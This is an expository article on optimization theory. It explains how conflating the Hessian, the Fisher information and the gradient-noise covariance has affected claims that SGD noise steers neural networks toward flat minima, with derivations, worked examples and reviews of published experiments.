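# How confusing the Hessian, the Fisher information and gradient noise has misled claims about flat minima

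## The matrices and what each one measures

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the training loss is low and stays low when the weights shift a little. At a sharp minimum, the same shift raises the loss a lot. Since the 1990s researchers have argued that networks in flat minima make better predictions on new data, and more recently that the randomness of training pushes networks towards them. These arguments use three matrices. The Hessian of the loss measures curvature, the Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, and the covariance of the gradients from individual training examples measures noise. The three are equal under strict conditions, but many papers have treated them as equal in general. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020)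 argue that this confusion led to a basic misunderstanding in several studies of generalization.

### Loss, gradient and noise

The training set has $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. A network with weights $\theta$ maps an input to a vector of outputs $z$, which determines a probability $p_\theta(y|x)$ for each possible label. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the actual label, $\ell_i(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_i|x_i)$. The training loss $L$ is the average of $\ell_i$ over all $N$ examples. In classification, the probabilities usually come from the softmax function, which exponentiates the outputs and rescales them to sum to one, and the loss is then called cross-entropy. Squared error is also, up to a constant, the negative log-probability of the label under a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on the network's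 output.

The gradient $g = \nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Computing it exactly takes a pass through the whole training set, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random minibatch of $B$ examples and takes a step whose size depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

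The minibatch gradient equals $g$ on average, but on any particular step it differs from $g$ by a random amount, called the minibatch noise. The test loss is an average like the training loss, but over examples not used in training. The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss, and it is what flatness is supposed to predict.

### Curvature, sensitivity and spread

The Hessian collects the second derivatives of the training loss:

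$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla^2 \ell_i$$

At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, a small step $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Papers on flatness usually report either the largest eigenvalue, which is the largest curvature in any direction, or the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

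The Fisher information looks similar on paper but uses the labels differently:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y|x_i)}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y|x_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y|x_i)^\top\right]$$

For each training input, the expectation in $F$ is over labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities, so the actual label $y_i$ does not appear. $F$ measures how fast the predictions change as the weights move. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) explains that the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the predictions at $\theta$ and at $\theta + \delta$ is about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$.

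Put the actual labels back in and the formula gives the gradient second moment:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla \ell_i \, \nabla \ell_i^\top$$

The trace of $C$ is the average squared length of a single example's gradient. Subtracting the contribution of the mean gradient $g$ from $C$ leaves the gradient-noise covariance, $S = C - g g^\top$, which measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. For a minibatch of $B$ independently drawn examples, the noise in the average gradient has covariance $S/B$.

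$C$ and $S$ are equal where the mean gradient is zero and differ elsewhere, but much of the literature uses one for the other without comment. Thomas and colleagues, following Yaida, note that most analyses that model SGD as a continuous-time process implicitly confuse the two.

Noise and curvature are different kinds of quantity, as rescaling the loss shows. If the loss is multiplied by ten, every entry of $H$ grows tenfold, while the entries of $C$ and $S$ grow a hundredfold. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, use this to point out that a law of the form "$S$ is proportional to $H$" needs a constant that has the units of the loss.

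### Splitting the Hessian

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule breaks $H$ into two parts. Write $J_i$ for the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $A_i$ for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^\top A_i J_i}_{\text{GGN}} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_k}\, \nabla^2 z_k(x_i)}_{\text{residual}}$$

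The first part is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). It is the Hessian you get by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights, so it includes the loss function's curvature but not the network's. For the usual convex losses, the GGN has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature in $H$ must come from the residual.

A network with two weights in a row makes this concrete. Let the input be 1, the output $uv$, the target 1 and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$. The two parts are

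$$\text{GGN} = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & uv \\ uv & u^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{residual} = (uv - 1)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $u = v = 0$ the GGN is zero, but $H$ has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so all the curvature comes from the residual term. At $u = v = 1$ the network fits the target exactly, so the residual term is zero and $H$ equals the GGN.

The residual is a weighted sum whose weights are the output errors, so authors often drop it late in training, when those errors are small. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, call it the nonlinear modeling error and argue that dropping it is a mistake for some purposes, since it is the only part of $H$ with second-order information about the network itself. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones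 through unchanged, still have a residual. They are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, so the within-layer part of the residual disappears, but the cross-layer part remains because weights in different layers multiply one another, as $u$ and $v$ do above.

### Why the Fisher information equals the GGN

Differentiating $-\log p$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2(-\log p) = (\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}$$

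We average over labels, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. The weight cancels the $p$ in the denominator, so the last term becomes the second derivative of the sum of all the label probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term is zero. $F$ is therefore also the average of $\nabla^2(-\log p)$ over hypothetical labels, while $H$ is the average of the same second derivatives over the actual labels.

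Substituting the chain-rule split into that second formula connects $F$ to the GGN. The output error is $z - y$ for squared error and $\pi - e_y$ for softmax with cross-entropy, where $\pi$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the label and zeros elsewhere. If the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions, both errors average to zero, and so does the residual. The matrix $A_i$ is the identity for squared error and $\text{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$ for softmax with cross-entropy. Neither expression contains the label, so averaging over labels doesn't change $A_i$, and $F$ equals the GGN exactly at any weights, trained or untrained. Martens shows that the same holds for a wide class of losses in which the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label.

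The GGN depends on where the network stops and the loss begins, and it equals $F$ only if the softmax counts as part of the loss. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, discuss treating the probability of the correct label as the network's output instead. The GGN formula then gives $C$, so calling $C$ "a Gauss-Newton matrix" is formally true but not very helpful.

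### Two matrices called "empirical Fisher"

The term "empirical Fisher" adds to the confusion because it refers to two different matrices. In statistics, the Fisher information averages over the true distribution of inputs as well as over the model's labels. The true input distribution is unknown, so $F$ as written above approximates this matrix by averaging over the training inputs. Kunstner and colleagues report that authors close to statistics call $F$ the "empirical Fisher". Machine-learning authors mostly call $F$ the Fisher and use "empirical Fisher" for $C$, which takes both inputs and labels from the training set.

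Recent papers still use the term both ways. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies it to $F$, while *Fishers for Free?* (2025) applies it to $C$ and adds that $C$ remains popular as a measure of how important each weight is. Readers have to check which labels go into the formula to know which matrix the term refers to.

The machine-learning usage is the more misleading of the two, because "empirical" suggests a sample average that converges on the true quantity as the sample grows, and $C$ does not estimate $F$ in this way. To estimate $F$ by sampling, one draws a label at random from the network's predictions for each training input, computes the gradient as though that label were correct, and averages the outer products of these gradients. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) use Papyan's term "would-be" gradients for these in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC)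 From Scratch*, a tutorial on a widely used curvature approximation. One draw per input gives an unbiased estimate, and according to Kunstner and colleagues it takes no more computation than $C$.

More data does not remove the difference between $C$ and the other two matrices. Thomas and colleagues give the example of estimating a mean by fitting a Gaussian with its variance fixed at 1. In one dimension, $H$ and $F$ both equal 1 whatever the data. The gradient for each example $x_i$ is $\theta - x_i$, where $\theta$ is the estimated mean, so at the best fit $C$ is the variance of the data. If the data come from a distribution with variance 4, $C$ approaches 4 as the sample grows.

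A paper can switch from one matrix to another in a few lines. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026), on models that keep adjusting after training, first replaces $H$ with the Fisher information to avoid numerical trouble. It then replaces the expectation over the model's distribution with an average over the data, on the grounds that direct sampling from the model is not possible, and calls the result the empirical Fisher. The first replacement is justified for the reason given above, but the second changes the distribution, which is the only difference between $F$ and $C$.

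### A model with one weight

We can compute everything by hand for a logistic model with a single weight $w$ and an input that always equals 1. The model predicts label 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$ and label 0 with the remaining probability. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the observed label.

The slope of the loss on one example is $-(1-p)$ if the label is 1 and $+(1-p)$ if the label is 0, so the example contributes $(1-p)^2$ to $C$ in both cases. The second derivative is $p(1-p)$ for both labels. Since the output is $w$ itself, the residual is zero and $H = F = p(1-p)$. Computing $F$ from its definition gives the same result. The observed label has probability $p$ and squared slope $(1-p)^2$, and the other label has probability $1-p$ and squared slope $p^2$, so $F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$.

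We fix $w$ at about 4.6, so that the model predicts label 1 with probability 0.99, and vary the labels in a training set of 100 examples.

| Labels | $H = F$ | $C$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ones | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 99 ones, 1 zero | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 90 ones, 10 zeros | 0.0099 | 0.0981 | 0.0900 |

In the first row, every observed label has $p = 0.99$, and the curvature is 99 times as large as $C$. The noise is zero even though the curvature is not, because all hundred gradients equal −0.01 and every minibatch produces the same step.

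In the second row, 99 examples have $p = 0.99$ and one has $p = 0.01$. The single example labeled 0 contributes a gradient of +0.99, which cancels the gradients from the other 99, so this $w$ minimizes the loss. Here $C = (99 \times 0.0001 + 0.9801)/100 = 0.0099$, the same as $F$, and that one example contributes 99% of $C$. In the third row, the model errs ten times as often as its confidence implies, and $C$ is about ten times $F$.

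In this model, $S$ is the variance of the labels in the data, and $F$ is the variance that the model predicts for them. They agree when the model's confidence matches its error rate. When the model fits every label, they differ because the data have no variance left but the model still predicts some.

*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) says that $C$ and $F$ can differ significantly, particularly early in training or when a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match its error rate. The table supports the point about calibration, but the one about early training has at least one exception, which Kunstner and colleagues mention. At $w = 0$ the model gives both labels probability one half, so every squared slope and every second derivative is 0.25, and $C = F = H$ whatever the labels are. With 99 ones and a zero, however, $S$ is only 0.0099. So $C$ and $F$ can agree even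 when the model fits poorly, and their agreement does not show how large the noise is.

### When all three are equal

With many different inputs, an overall match between confidence and error rate is no longer enough. The labels at each input have to occur with the frequencies that the model predicts at that input. The second-derivative identity from earlier, averaged this time over the actual labels, gives

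$$H = C - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\nabla^2 p_\theta(y_i|x_i)}{p_\theta(y_i|x_i)}$$

If the data distribution equals the model distribution, the last term vanishes for the same reason that it vanished from $F$, and $C$ equals $F$ because the two differ only in where the labels come from. This equality of distributions is the general condition for $H = F = C$. Realizability is the assumption that some setting of the weights makes the model distribution match the true distribution of labels. Kunstner and colleagues add that there must also be enough data for training to find that setting.

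Most training sets attach one fixed label to each input. Zhang and colleagues observe that to match such data exactly, a softmax classifier must give every label probability 1, which happens only in the limit of infinitely large weights. The matrices do not approach each other in relative terms as the weights grow. In the one-weight model with every label fitted, $C/F = (1-p)/p$, which goes to zero as $p$ goes to 1.

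Thomas and colleagues prove that when the data and model distributions match only partly, the squared distance between any two of the matrices is at most a constant times the $\chi^2$ divergence between the distributions, which sums $(p_{\text{data}} - p_{\text{model}})^2 / p_{\text{model}}$ over the possible outcomes. This divergence is about 0.01, 0 and 0.82 for the three rows of the table. Dividing by $p_{\text{model}}$ makes it very sensitive to outcomes that the model treats as nearly impossible. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the sum, so a low average loss does not guarantee that the matrices are close.

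With a single weight, each matrix is one number, so two matrices can differ only in value. In a real network the matrices also have eigenvectors. Two matrices are called aligned when their eigenvectors are nearly the same, even if their eigenvalues are far apart. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) reports near-perfect overlap between the nine leading directions of the Hessian and those of the gradient covariance in a ten-class problem. This result is compatible with any of the ratios in the table.

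## The case that gradient noise steers training to flat minima

Researchers were looking for flat minima before anyone credited SGD with finding them. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They preferred such regions because one can round many of the weights coarsely there without changing the outputs much, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. By the minimum description length principle, models with shorter descriptions tend to generalize better.

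Their method used a penalty rather than noise to find flat minima. The penalty was added to the training error and grew as the box of tolerable weights around the current solution shrank. It contains the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to each weight, which for squared error are the diagonal entries of one example's contribution to the GGN. The penalty does not use the labels, so this early measure of flatness was closer to $F$ than to $C$. On a noisy two-class task with 200 training points, no classifier could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks with ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, compared with 0 to 0.25 points for ten networks trained with the penalty.

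### Large batches and sharp minima

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) connected flatness to batch size. They trained six classifiers with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set, using Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They ran each configuration five times from random starting points until the loss stopped improving.

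The eigenvalues of $H$ took too much compute to calculate, so they searched a small box around each solution for the point with the highest training loss. Their sharpness score is the rise in loss at that point, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. For a small enough box, the score is related to the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The table gives averages for a box in which each weight $w$ can move by up to $0.001(|w|+1)$.

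| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (images) | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
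| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (images) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks did fit the data. But they were 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch networks, and their test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 points lower. The loss around a large-batch solution rose steeply in only a few directions, about 5% of the space.

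Keskar and colleagues proposed that small-batch noise pushes the weights out of the basin of a sharp minimum but is too weak to push them out of a flat one. To explore this, they trained with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each epoch, and continued training each saved copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs led to sharp solutions with poor test accuracy, while later copies led to flatter and more accurate ones. This is consistent with the noisy phase finding a flat basin and the large-batch phase settling into it.

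One of their follow-up experiments weakens the link between sharpness and accuracy, though. When they trained on randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored images, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.88% accuracy with large batches and 63.05% with small ones. But its large-batch sharpness was still 271, about 21 times the small-batch value in the table.

Other researchers soon closed the accuracy gap while keeping large batches. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and trained for more epochs. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes training on the ImageNet image collection with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy, using a learning rate proportional to the batch size and a gradual warmup. These results count against batch size as the cause, but they are less of a problem for the noise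 explanation, because a higher learning rate also makes the random part of each step larger.

### The average loss in a noisy bowl

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, turned this into a formula. If the batch is large enough for the central limit theorem to apply, the minibatch noise is approximately Gaussian and one SGD step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta g(\theta_t) + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, S)$$

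For small steps, this approximates a stochastic differential equation, in which a steady drift and a continuous random motion act together:

$$d\theta = -g(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\; S^{1/2}\, dW$$

Here $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, and one SGD step covers a time $\eta$. The learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio $\eta/B$, so two runs with the same ratio should behave alike as long as the approximation holds.

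Two assumptions describe the end of training. The loss near the minimum $\theta_*$ is a quadratic bowl, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_*)^\top H(\theta-\theta_*)$, with zero loss at the bottom. The noise covariance equals the Hessian, which amounts to $C = H$ because $S$ and $C$ coincide where the mean gradient is zero. Let $z_i$ be the displacement along the $i$-th eigenvector of $H$, with curvature $\lambda_i$. The equation then splits into one independent equation per direction:

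$$dz_i = -\lambda_i z_i\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{B}}\; dW_i$$

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a particle on a spring under random kicks. Its long-run variance is the square of the noise coefficient divided by twice the strength of the pull:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i^2] = \frac{\eta\lambda_i/B}{2\lambda_i} = \frac{\eta}{2B}$$

The curvature cancels. A steep direction pulls the weights back harder but also receives stronger kicks, so the weights spread equally far in every direction. Adding up the loss over all directions gives

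$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}[z_i^2] = \frac{\eta}{4B}\,\text{tr}(H)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, an average loss of 0.1 corresponds to a Hessian trace of 400 when $B = 100$ and 40 when $B = 10$. If two runs have the same average loss, the one with ten times the noise must therefore be at a minimum with a tenth of the trace.

The trace of $H$ appears in the result only because of the assumption $C = H$; without it, the same steps give $(\eta/4B)\,\text{tr}(C)$. Taken literally, this assumption also conflicts with the assumption that the average loss is zero at the bottom of the bowl. The loss on a single example cannot be negative, so if the average is zero, every example has zero loss and zero gradient there. There is then no gradient noise at the bottom, but $C = H$ requires noise wherever there is curvature.

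Gradient noise can favour flat minima without $C = H$, though less strongly. Jastrzębski and colleagues also consider constant noise of equal strength in every direction, acting for long enough to reach equilibrium. If two minima $a$ and $b$ are equally deep, the odds of finding the weights near $a$ rather than $b$ are $\sqrt{\det H_b/\det H_a}$, so the weights are more likely to be near the wider minimum. Reaching this equilibrium can take exponentially long, so they do not apply the result directly to real training.

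### Experiments on the ratio of learning rate to batch size

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the role of $\eta/B$ on VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers, using CIFAR-10. Training with $\eta = 0.001$ and $B = 128$ gave nearly the same learning curve as training with both numbers multiplied by five. Cycling the batch size between 128 and 640 had nearly the same effect as cycling the learning rate between 0.001 and 0.005. Raising $\eta$ in proportion to $B$ reproduced the small-batch curve better than raising it in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$. The match failed when they multiplied both numbers by too large a factor, and it failed at a smaller factor when the training set was smaller, as they had expected from the approximations.

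To test the effect on curvature, they trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Among networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly, a higher $\eta/B$ was associated with a smaller largest eigenvalue of $H$, a smaller Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and better validation accuracy. They did not compute the trace, which is the quantity in the formula, because it required too much computation. On VGG-11, training with a constant learning rate ended with a largest eigenvalue of 19.5 and 88.2% test accuracy, while cycling the batch size ended with 9.0 and 90.2%.

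They also replaced 25% or 50% of the labels in MNIST with random ones and trained networks until they had memorized the random labels. Networks trained with a higher $\eta/B$ still did better on clean validation data. All the networks had fitted the random labels, so this advantage did not come from failing to learn them.

Together these experiments are good evidence that $\eta/B$ affects both curvature and generalization. They do not test the assumption $C = H$, because changing $\eta/B$ changes the size of the noise but does not show how the noise is distributed across directions.

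### Escaping with noise of the same size

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, held the size of the noise fixed and changed its directions. Suppose the weights start at a minimum and receive noise with covariance $\Sigma$, which for SGD is $(\eta/B)S$. After a short time $t$ they have spread out with covariance of about $t\Sigma$. A displacement $\delta$ raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, so the average rise is

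$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_0)] \approx \frac{t}{2}\,\text{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

Zhu and colleagues call this rise the escaping efficiency and use $\text{tr}(H\Sigma)$ as its indicator. The trace is large when the noise is strong in the directions where the loss curves sharply.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and its loss has curvature 100 in one direction and none in the other 999. Let the total noise, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$, be 1. Isotropic noise, which has equal strength in all directions, puts a thousandth of this total in the steep direction, so the indicator is 0.1. Noise with the same total but covariance proportional to $H$ is all in the steep direction, so the indicator is 100 and the loss initially rises a thousand times as fast.

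Their general result requires $H$ to have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, and the noise to have at least some fixed fraction of its proportional share along the top eigenvector of $H$. The advantage over isotropic noise then grows as a power of the number of weights. The noise condition is much weaker than $C = H$ because it constrains the noise in only one direction.

To test the idea in a network, they took 1,200 Fashion-MNIST images, gave 200 of them random labels, and trained a network of 11,330 weights by full-batch gradient descent for 3,000 steps. It reached 100% training accuracy at a sharp minimum. They then continued training from that point with either SGD or gradient descent plus artificial noise of the same size as SGD's. SGD left the sharp minimum and reached a flatter one with better test accuracy. Gradient descent did the same with noise along the 20 leading directions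 of the gradient covariance, along the 20 leading directions of $H$, or along the top eigenvector of $H$ alone. With isotropic noise, it stayed near the starting point, both at the matched size and at the best strength they could find. They measured flatness as the average rise in loss under small random shifts of the weights, which is proportional to the trace of $H$ when the shifts are small.

They found a similar gap between SGD and isotropic noise with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number images. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the correlations with $\eta/B$, because the matched runs differed only in the direction of their noise.

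The size of the advantage depends on the set-up, however. In *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise*, Wen, Luk and colleagues (2020) added noise to large-batch training from the start, rather than after training had reached a minimum. On CIFAR-100 with a 16-layer VGG network, validation accuracy was 72.83% with batches of 128 and 69.45% with batches of 4,096. Adding isotropic noise to the large batches raised accuracy to 71.35%, more than half of the way to the small-batch result. Noise with the diagonal of $C$ as its covariance raised it to 72.11%, although diagonal noise had failed to escape the minimum in the Fashion-MNIST experiment of Zhu and colleagues.

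### Curvature inside an exponential

The indicator $\text{tr}(H\Sigma)$ covers only the short time just after SGD leaves a minimum. In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) calculated how long SGD takes to leave the valley entirely. They adapted Kramers' theory from physics, which gives the average time a randomly moving particle takes to cross a barrier.

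For a particle under constant noise of strength $D$, the escape time grows as $\exp(\Delta L/D)$, where $\Delta L$ is the height of the barrier. The curvature of the valley appears only in a factor in front of the exponential. Xie and colleagues replaced the constant with $D = (\eta/2B)H$, so that the noise in a valley is proportional to its curvature. The average escape time becomes

$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{\kappa_b}\,\exp\left[\left(\frac{s}{\kappa_a} + \frac{1-s}{\kappa_b}\right)\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\right]$$

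Here $\kappa_a$ is the curvature at the minimum $a$ in the direction of escape, and $\kappa_b$ is the size of the negative curvature in that direction at $b$, the lowest pass out of the valley. The parameter $s$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the climb over which the minimum sets the noise strength. The pass sets it over the rest.

For example, suppose a sharp valley has curvature 50 and a flat one has curvature 10. Both have a barrier of 0.1, and training uses $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 100$. The factor $2B\,\Delta L/\eta$ is then $2 \times 100 \times 0.1/0.1 = 200$. With $s$ near 1, the exponent is about $200/50 = 4$ for the sharp valley and $200/10 = 20$ for the flat one. If the passes have equal curvature, SGD stays in the flat valley about $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million, times as long as in the sharp one.

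With constant noise the exponents would be equal, since the barriers are equal. In one dimension the escape time is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{\kappa_a}$, so the two times differ by a factor of $\sqrt{50/10}$, about 2.2. Xie and colleagues mean this difference when they say that SGD favours flat minima exponentially and white noise only polynomially.

The formula also gives a reason for the large-batch results. Doubling $B$ to 200 raises the exponent for the sharp valley from 4 to 8, so a run takes about 55 times as long to leave it. The exact numbers are less reliable for the sharp valley, because the theory assumes that noise is weak compared with the barrier. Xie and colleagues suggest an exponent above 6 as a rule of thumb, and the sharp valley's original exponent is only 4.

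They tested the formula on small networks with ten hidden units and four tabular datasets, repeating each measurement of the escape time 100 times. The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with $B$ and with $1/\eta$, as the formula predicts. To vary the sharpness, they replaced the loss $f(\theta)$ with $f(\sqrt{k}\,\theta)$, which multiplies $H$ by $k$. The logarithm of the escape time was linear in $1/k$ for SGD, while the escape rate under injected white noise was only proportional to $k$.

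These tests support the exponential, but the sharpness test cannot show that $C = H$. Replacing $\theta$ with $\sqrt{k}\,\theta$ multiplies each example's gradient by $\sqrt{k}$, so $C$ and $H$ both grow by a factor of $k$. Their ratio stays the same, and the plot would be linear in $1/k$ even if $C$ were a hundredth of $H$. Also, an "escape" in these runs meant that some weight had moved more than a set distance from its starting value, whether or not the network had reached another valley.

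### The steps from C to H

The formulas of Jastrzębski and Xie both depend on replacing the noise covariance with the Hessian. In full, the replacement is $S \approx C \approx F \approx H$. The papers get from the covariance to the Hessian by different steps and give different reasons for them.

| Paper | From $S$ to $C$ | From $C$ to $F$ | From $F$ to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jastrzębski and colleagues | The mean gradient is much smaller than individual gradients | No separate step | Straight from $C$ to $H$, assuming realizability |
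| Zhu and colleagues | Noise exceeds the mean gradient late in training | "Fisher" already means the matrix with actual labels | The two are equal at the true parameters, and training ends near them |
| Xie and colleagues | Noise exceeds the mean gradient near critical points | An equals sign, with no separate reason | A textbook result near minima, with the two papers above as precedents |

Jastrzębski and colleagues argue in an appendix that $H$ is close to $C$. They use the identity from the previous section, which writes $H$ as $C$ minus the average of $\nabla^2 p/p$, and argue that this average is close to zero if the model reproduces the distribution of the labels. Their argument doesn't use the true Fisher information. Zhang and colleagues observed that this realizability condition cannot be met when the labels are fixed.

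Zhu and colleagues connect $S$ to the Hessian of the training loss through five approximations and one exact equality. The first three approximations go from $S$ to $C$ at the current weights, then to $C$ at the true parameters, and then from the training sample to the whole population. For the population at the true parameters, the actual labels follow the model's predictions, so $C$, $F$ and $H$ are equal. The last two approximations return to the Hessian of the training loss at the current weights. Large $N$ justifies the steps between sample and population, and closeness to the true parameters justifies the steps between settings of the weights.

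That second condition is hard to reconcile with how Zhu and colleagues use the result. A theory of escape requires the noise to follow the curvature at the sharp minimum SGD is about to leave. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, this minimum fits 200 random labels, so there is little reason to think it is near the true parameters. But their experimental case does not depend on the chain, because they measured the noise along the top eigenvector of $H$ directly during training and found enough to meet their condition.

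They also prove that $C$ is approximately $\delta^2 H$ near a minimum, for a network with one hidden layer, a fixed output layer and squared error, where a threshold keeps the output between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The two matrices are then aligned, but in their experiment, where $\delta = 0.001$, $C$ is about a millionth of $H$. Alignment is enough for their comparison with isotropic noise of equal size, because a common factor cancels, but the difference in size contradicts the equality that the other two papers assume.

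Xie and colleagues make the replacement in a single line, $C/B = F/B \approx H/B$, where the matrix they call Fisher is again computed from the actual labels. They support it with citations and measurements on small networks. The size of the noise matters a great deal in their formula because it divides the barrier height inside the exponential. If the noise were half as large as $H$ implies, the exponents in the worked example would be 8 and 40 instead of 4 and 20.

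### A version that needs less than equality

Gradient noise can favour flat minima even if these numbers are wrong. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a landscape with a sharp and a flat valley of equal depth. They set the noise covariance proportional to $H$ and found that stronger noise made a run more likely to end in the flat valley. They report the same qualitative behaviour for any rule under which noise increases with curvature.

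Yang and colleagues also followed the process in networks trained on MNIST by switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at different points in a run. Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, so it descends to the bottom of whichever valley the weights are in. Later switches led to flatter valleys with lower test loss, up to a "freezing" point after which the valley stayed much the same. Across learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, a higher $\eta/B$ delayed freezing and led to flatter final solutions. Test accuracy varied only weakly, so the experiment is better evidence that noise steers training to flat valleys than that flat valleys generalize better.

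The evidence that gradient noise increases with curvature now extends beyond classifiers to diffusion models, which generate data by reversing a gradual addition of noise. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a positive correlation between the gradient noise covariance and $H$ for these models and finds it in several layers of a trained one. Researchers still dispute whether such a correlation always leads to flatness. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) presents a solvable model in which SGD minimizes the fluctuation of the gradients and reaches flat minima only when low fluctuation and low curvature occur together.

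## The case that gradient noise and curvature are different things

The formulas that link gradient noise to flat minima work only if the noise covariance $C$ can stand in for the Hessian. Kunstner and colleagues examined one step in that substitution, from $C$ to the Fisher information $F$, and concluded that $C$ does not in general capture curvature. They cite the papers by Jastrzębski and Zhu as examples of using $C$ as curvature to explain SGD. They find this use more worrying than a poorly designed optimizer, because it can lead researchers to false conclusions about how networks behave.

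### Squared errors as weights

Take squared error and a network with one output $f$. Let $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be the output error on example $i$, and let $\nabla f_i$ be the gradient of the output at $x_i$. The gradient of the loss on that example is $r_i \nabla f_i$, so

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i^2\, \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top, \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top, \qquad H = F + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i \nabla^2 f_i$$

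As the fit improves, the second term of $H$ shrinks in proportion to the errors, so $H$ approaches $F$. $C$ shrinks in proportion to the squared errors. If every error falls from 1 to 0.01 and the output gradients stay the same, $C$ falls to a ten-thousandth of its size and $F$ does not change. At a perfect fit, $C$ is zero and $H$ equals $F$, which is generally nonzero.

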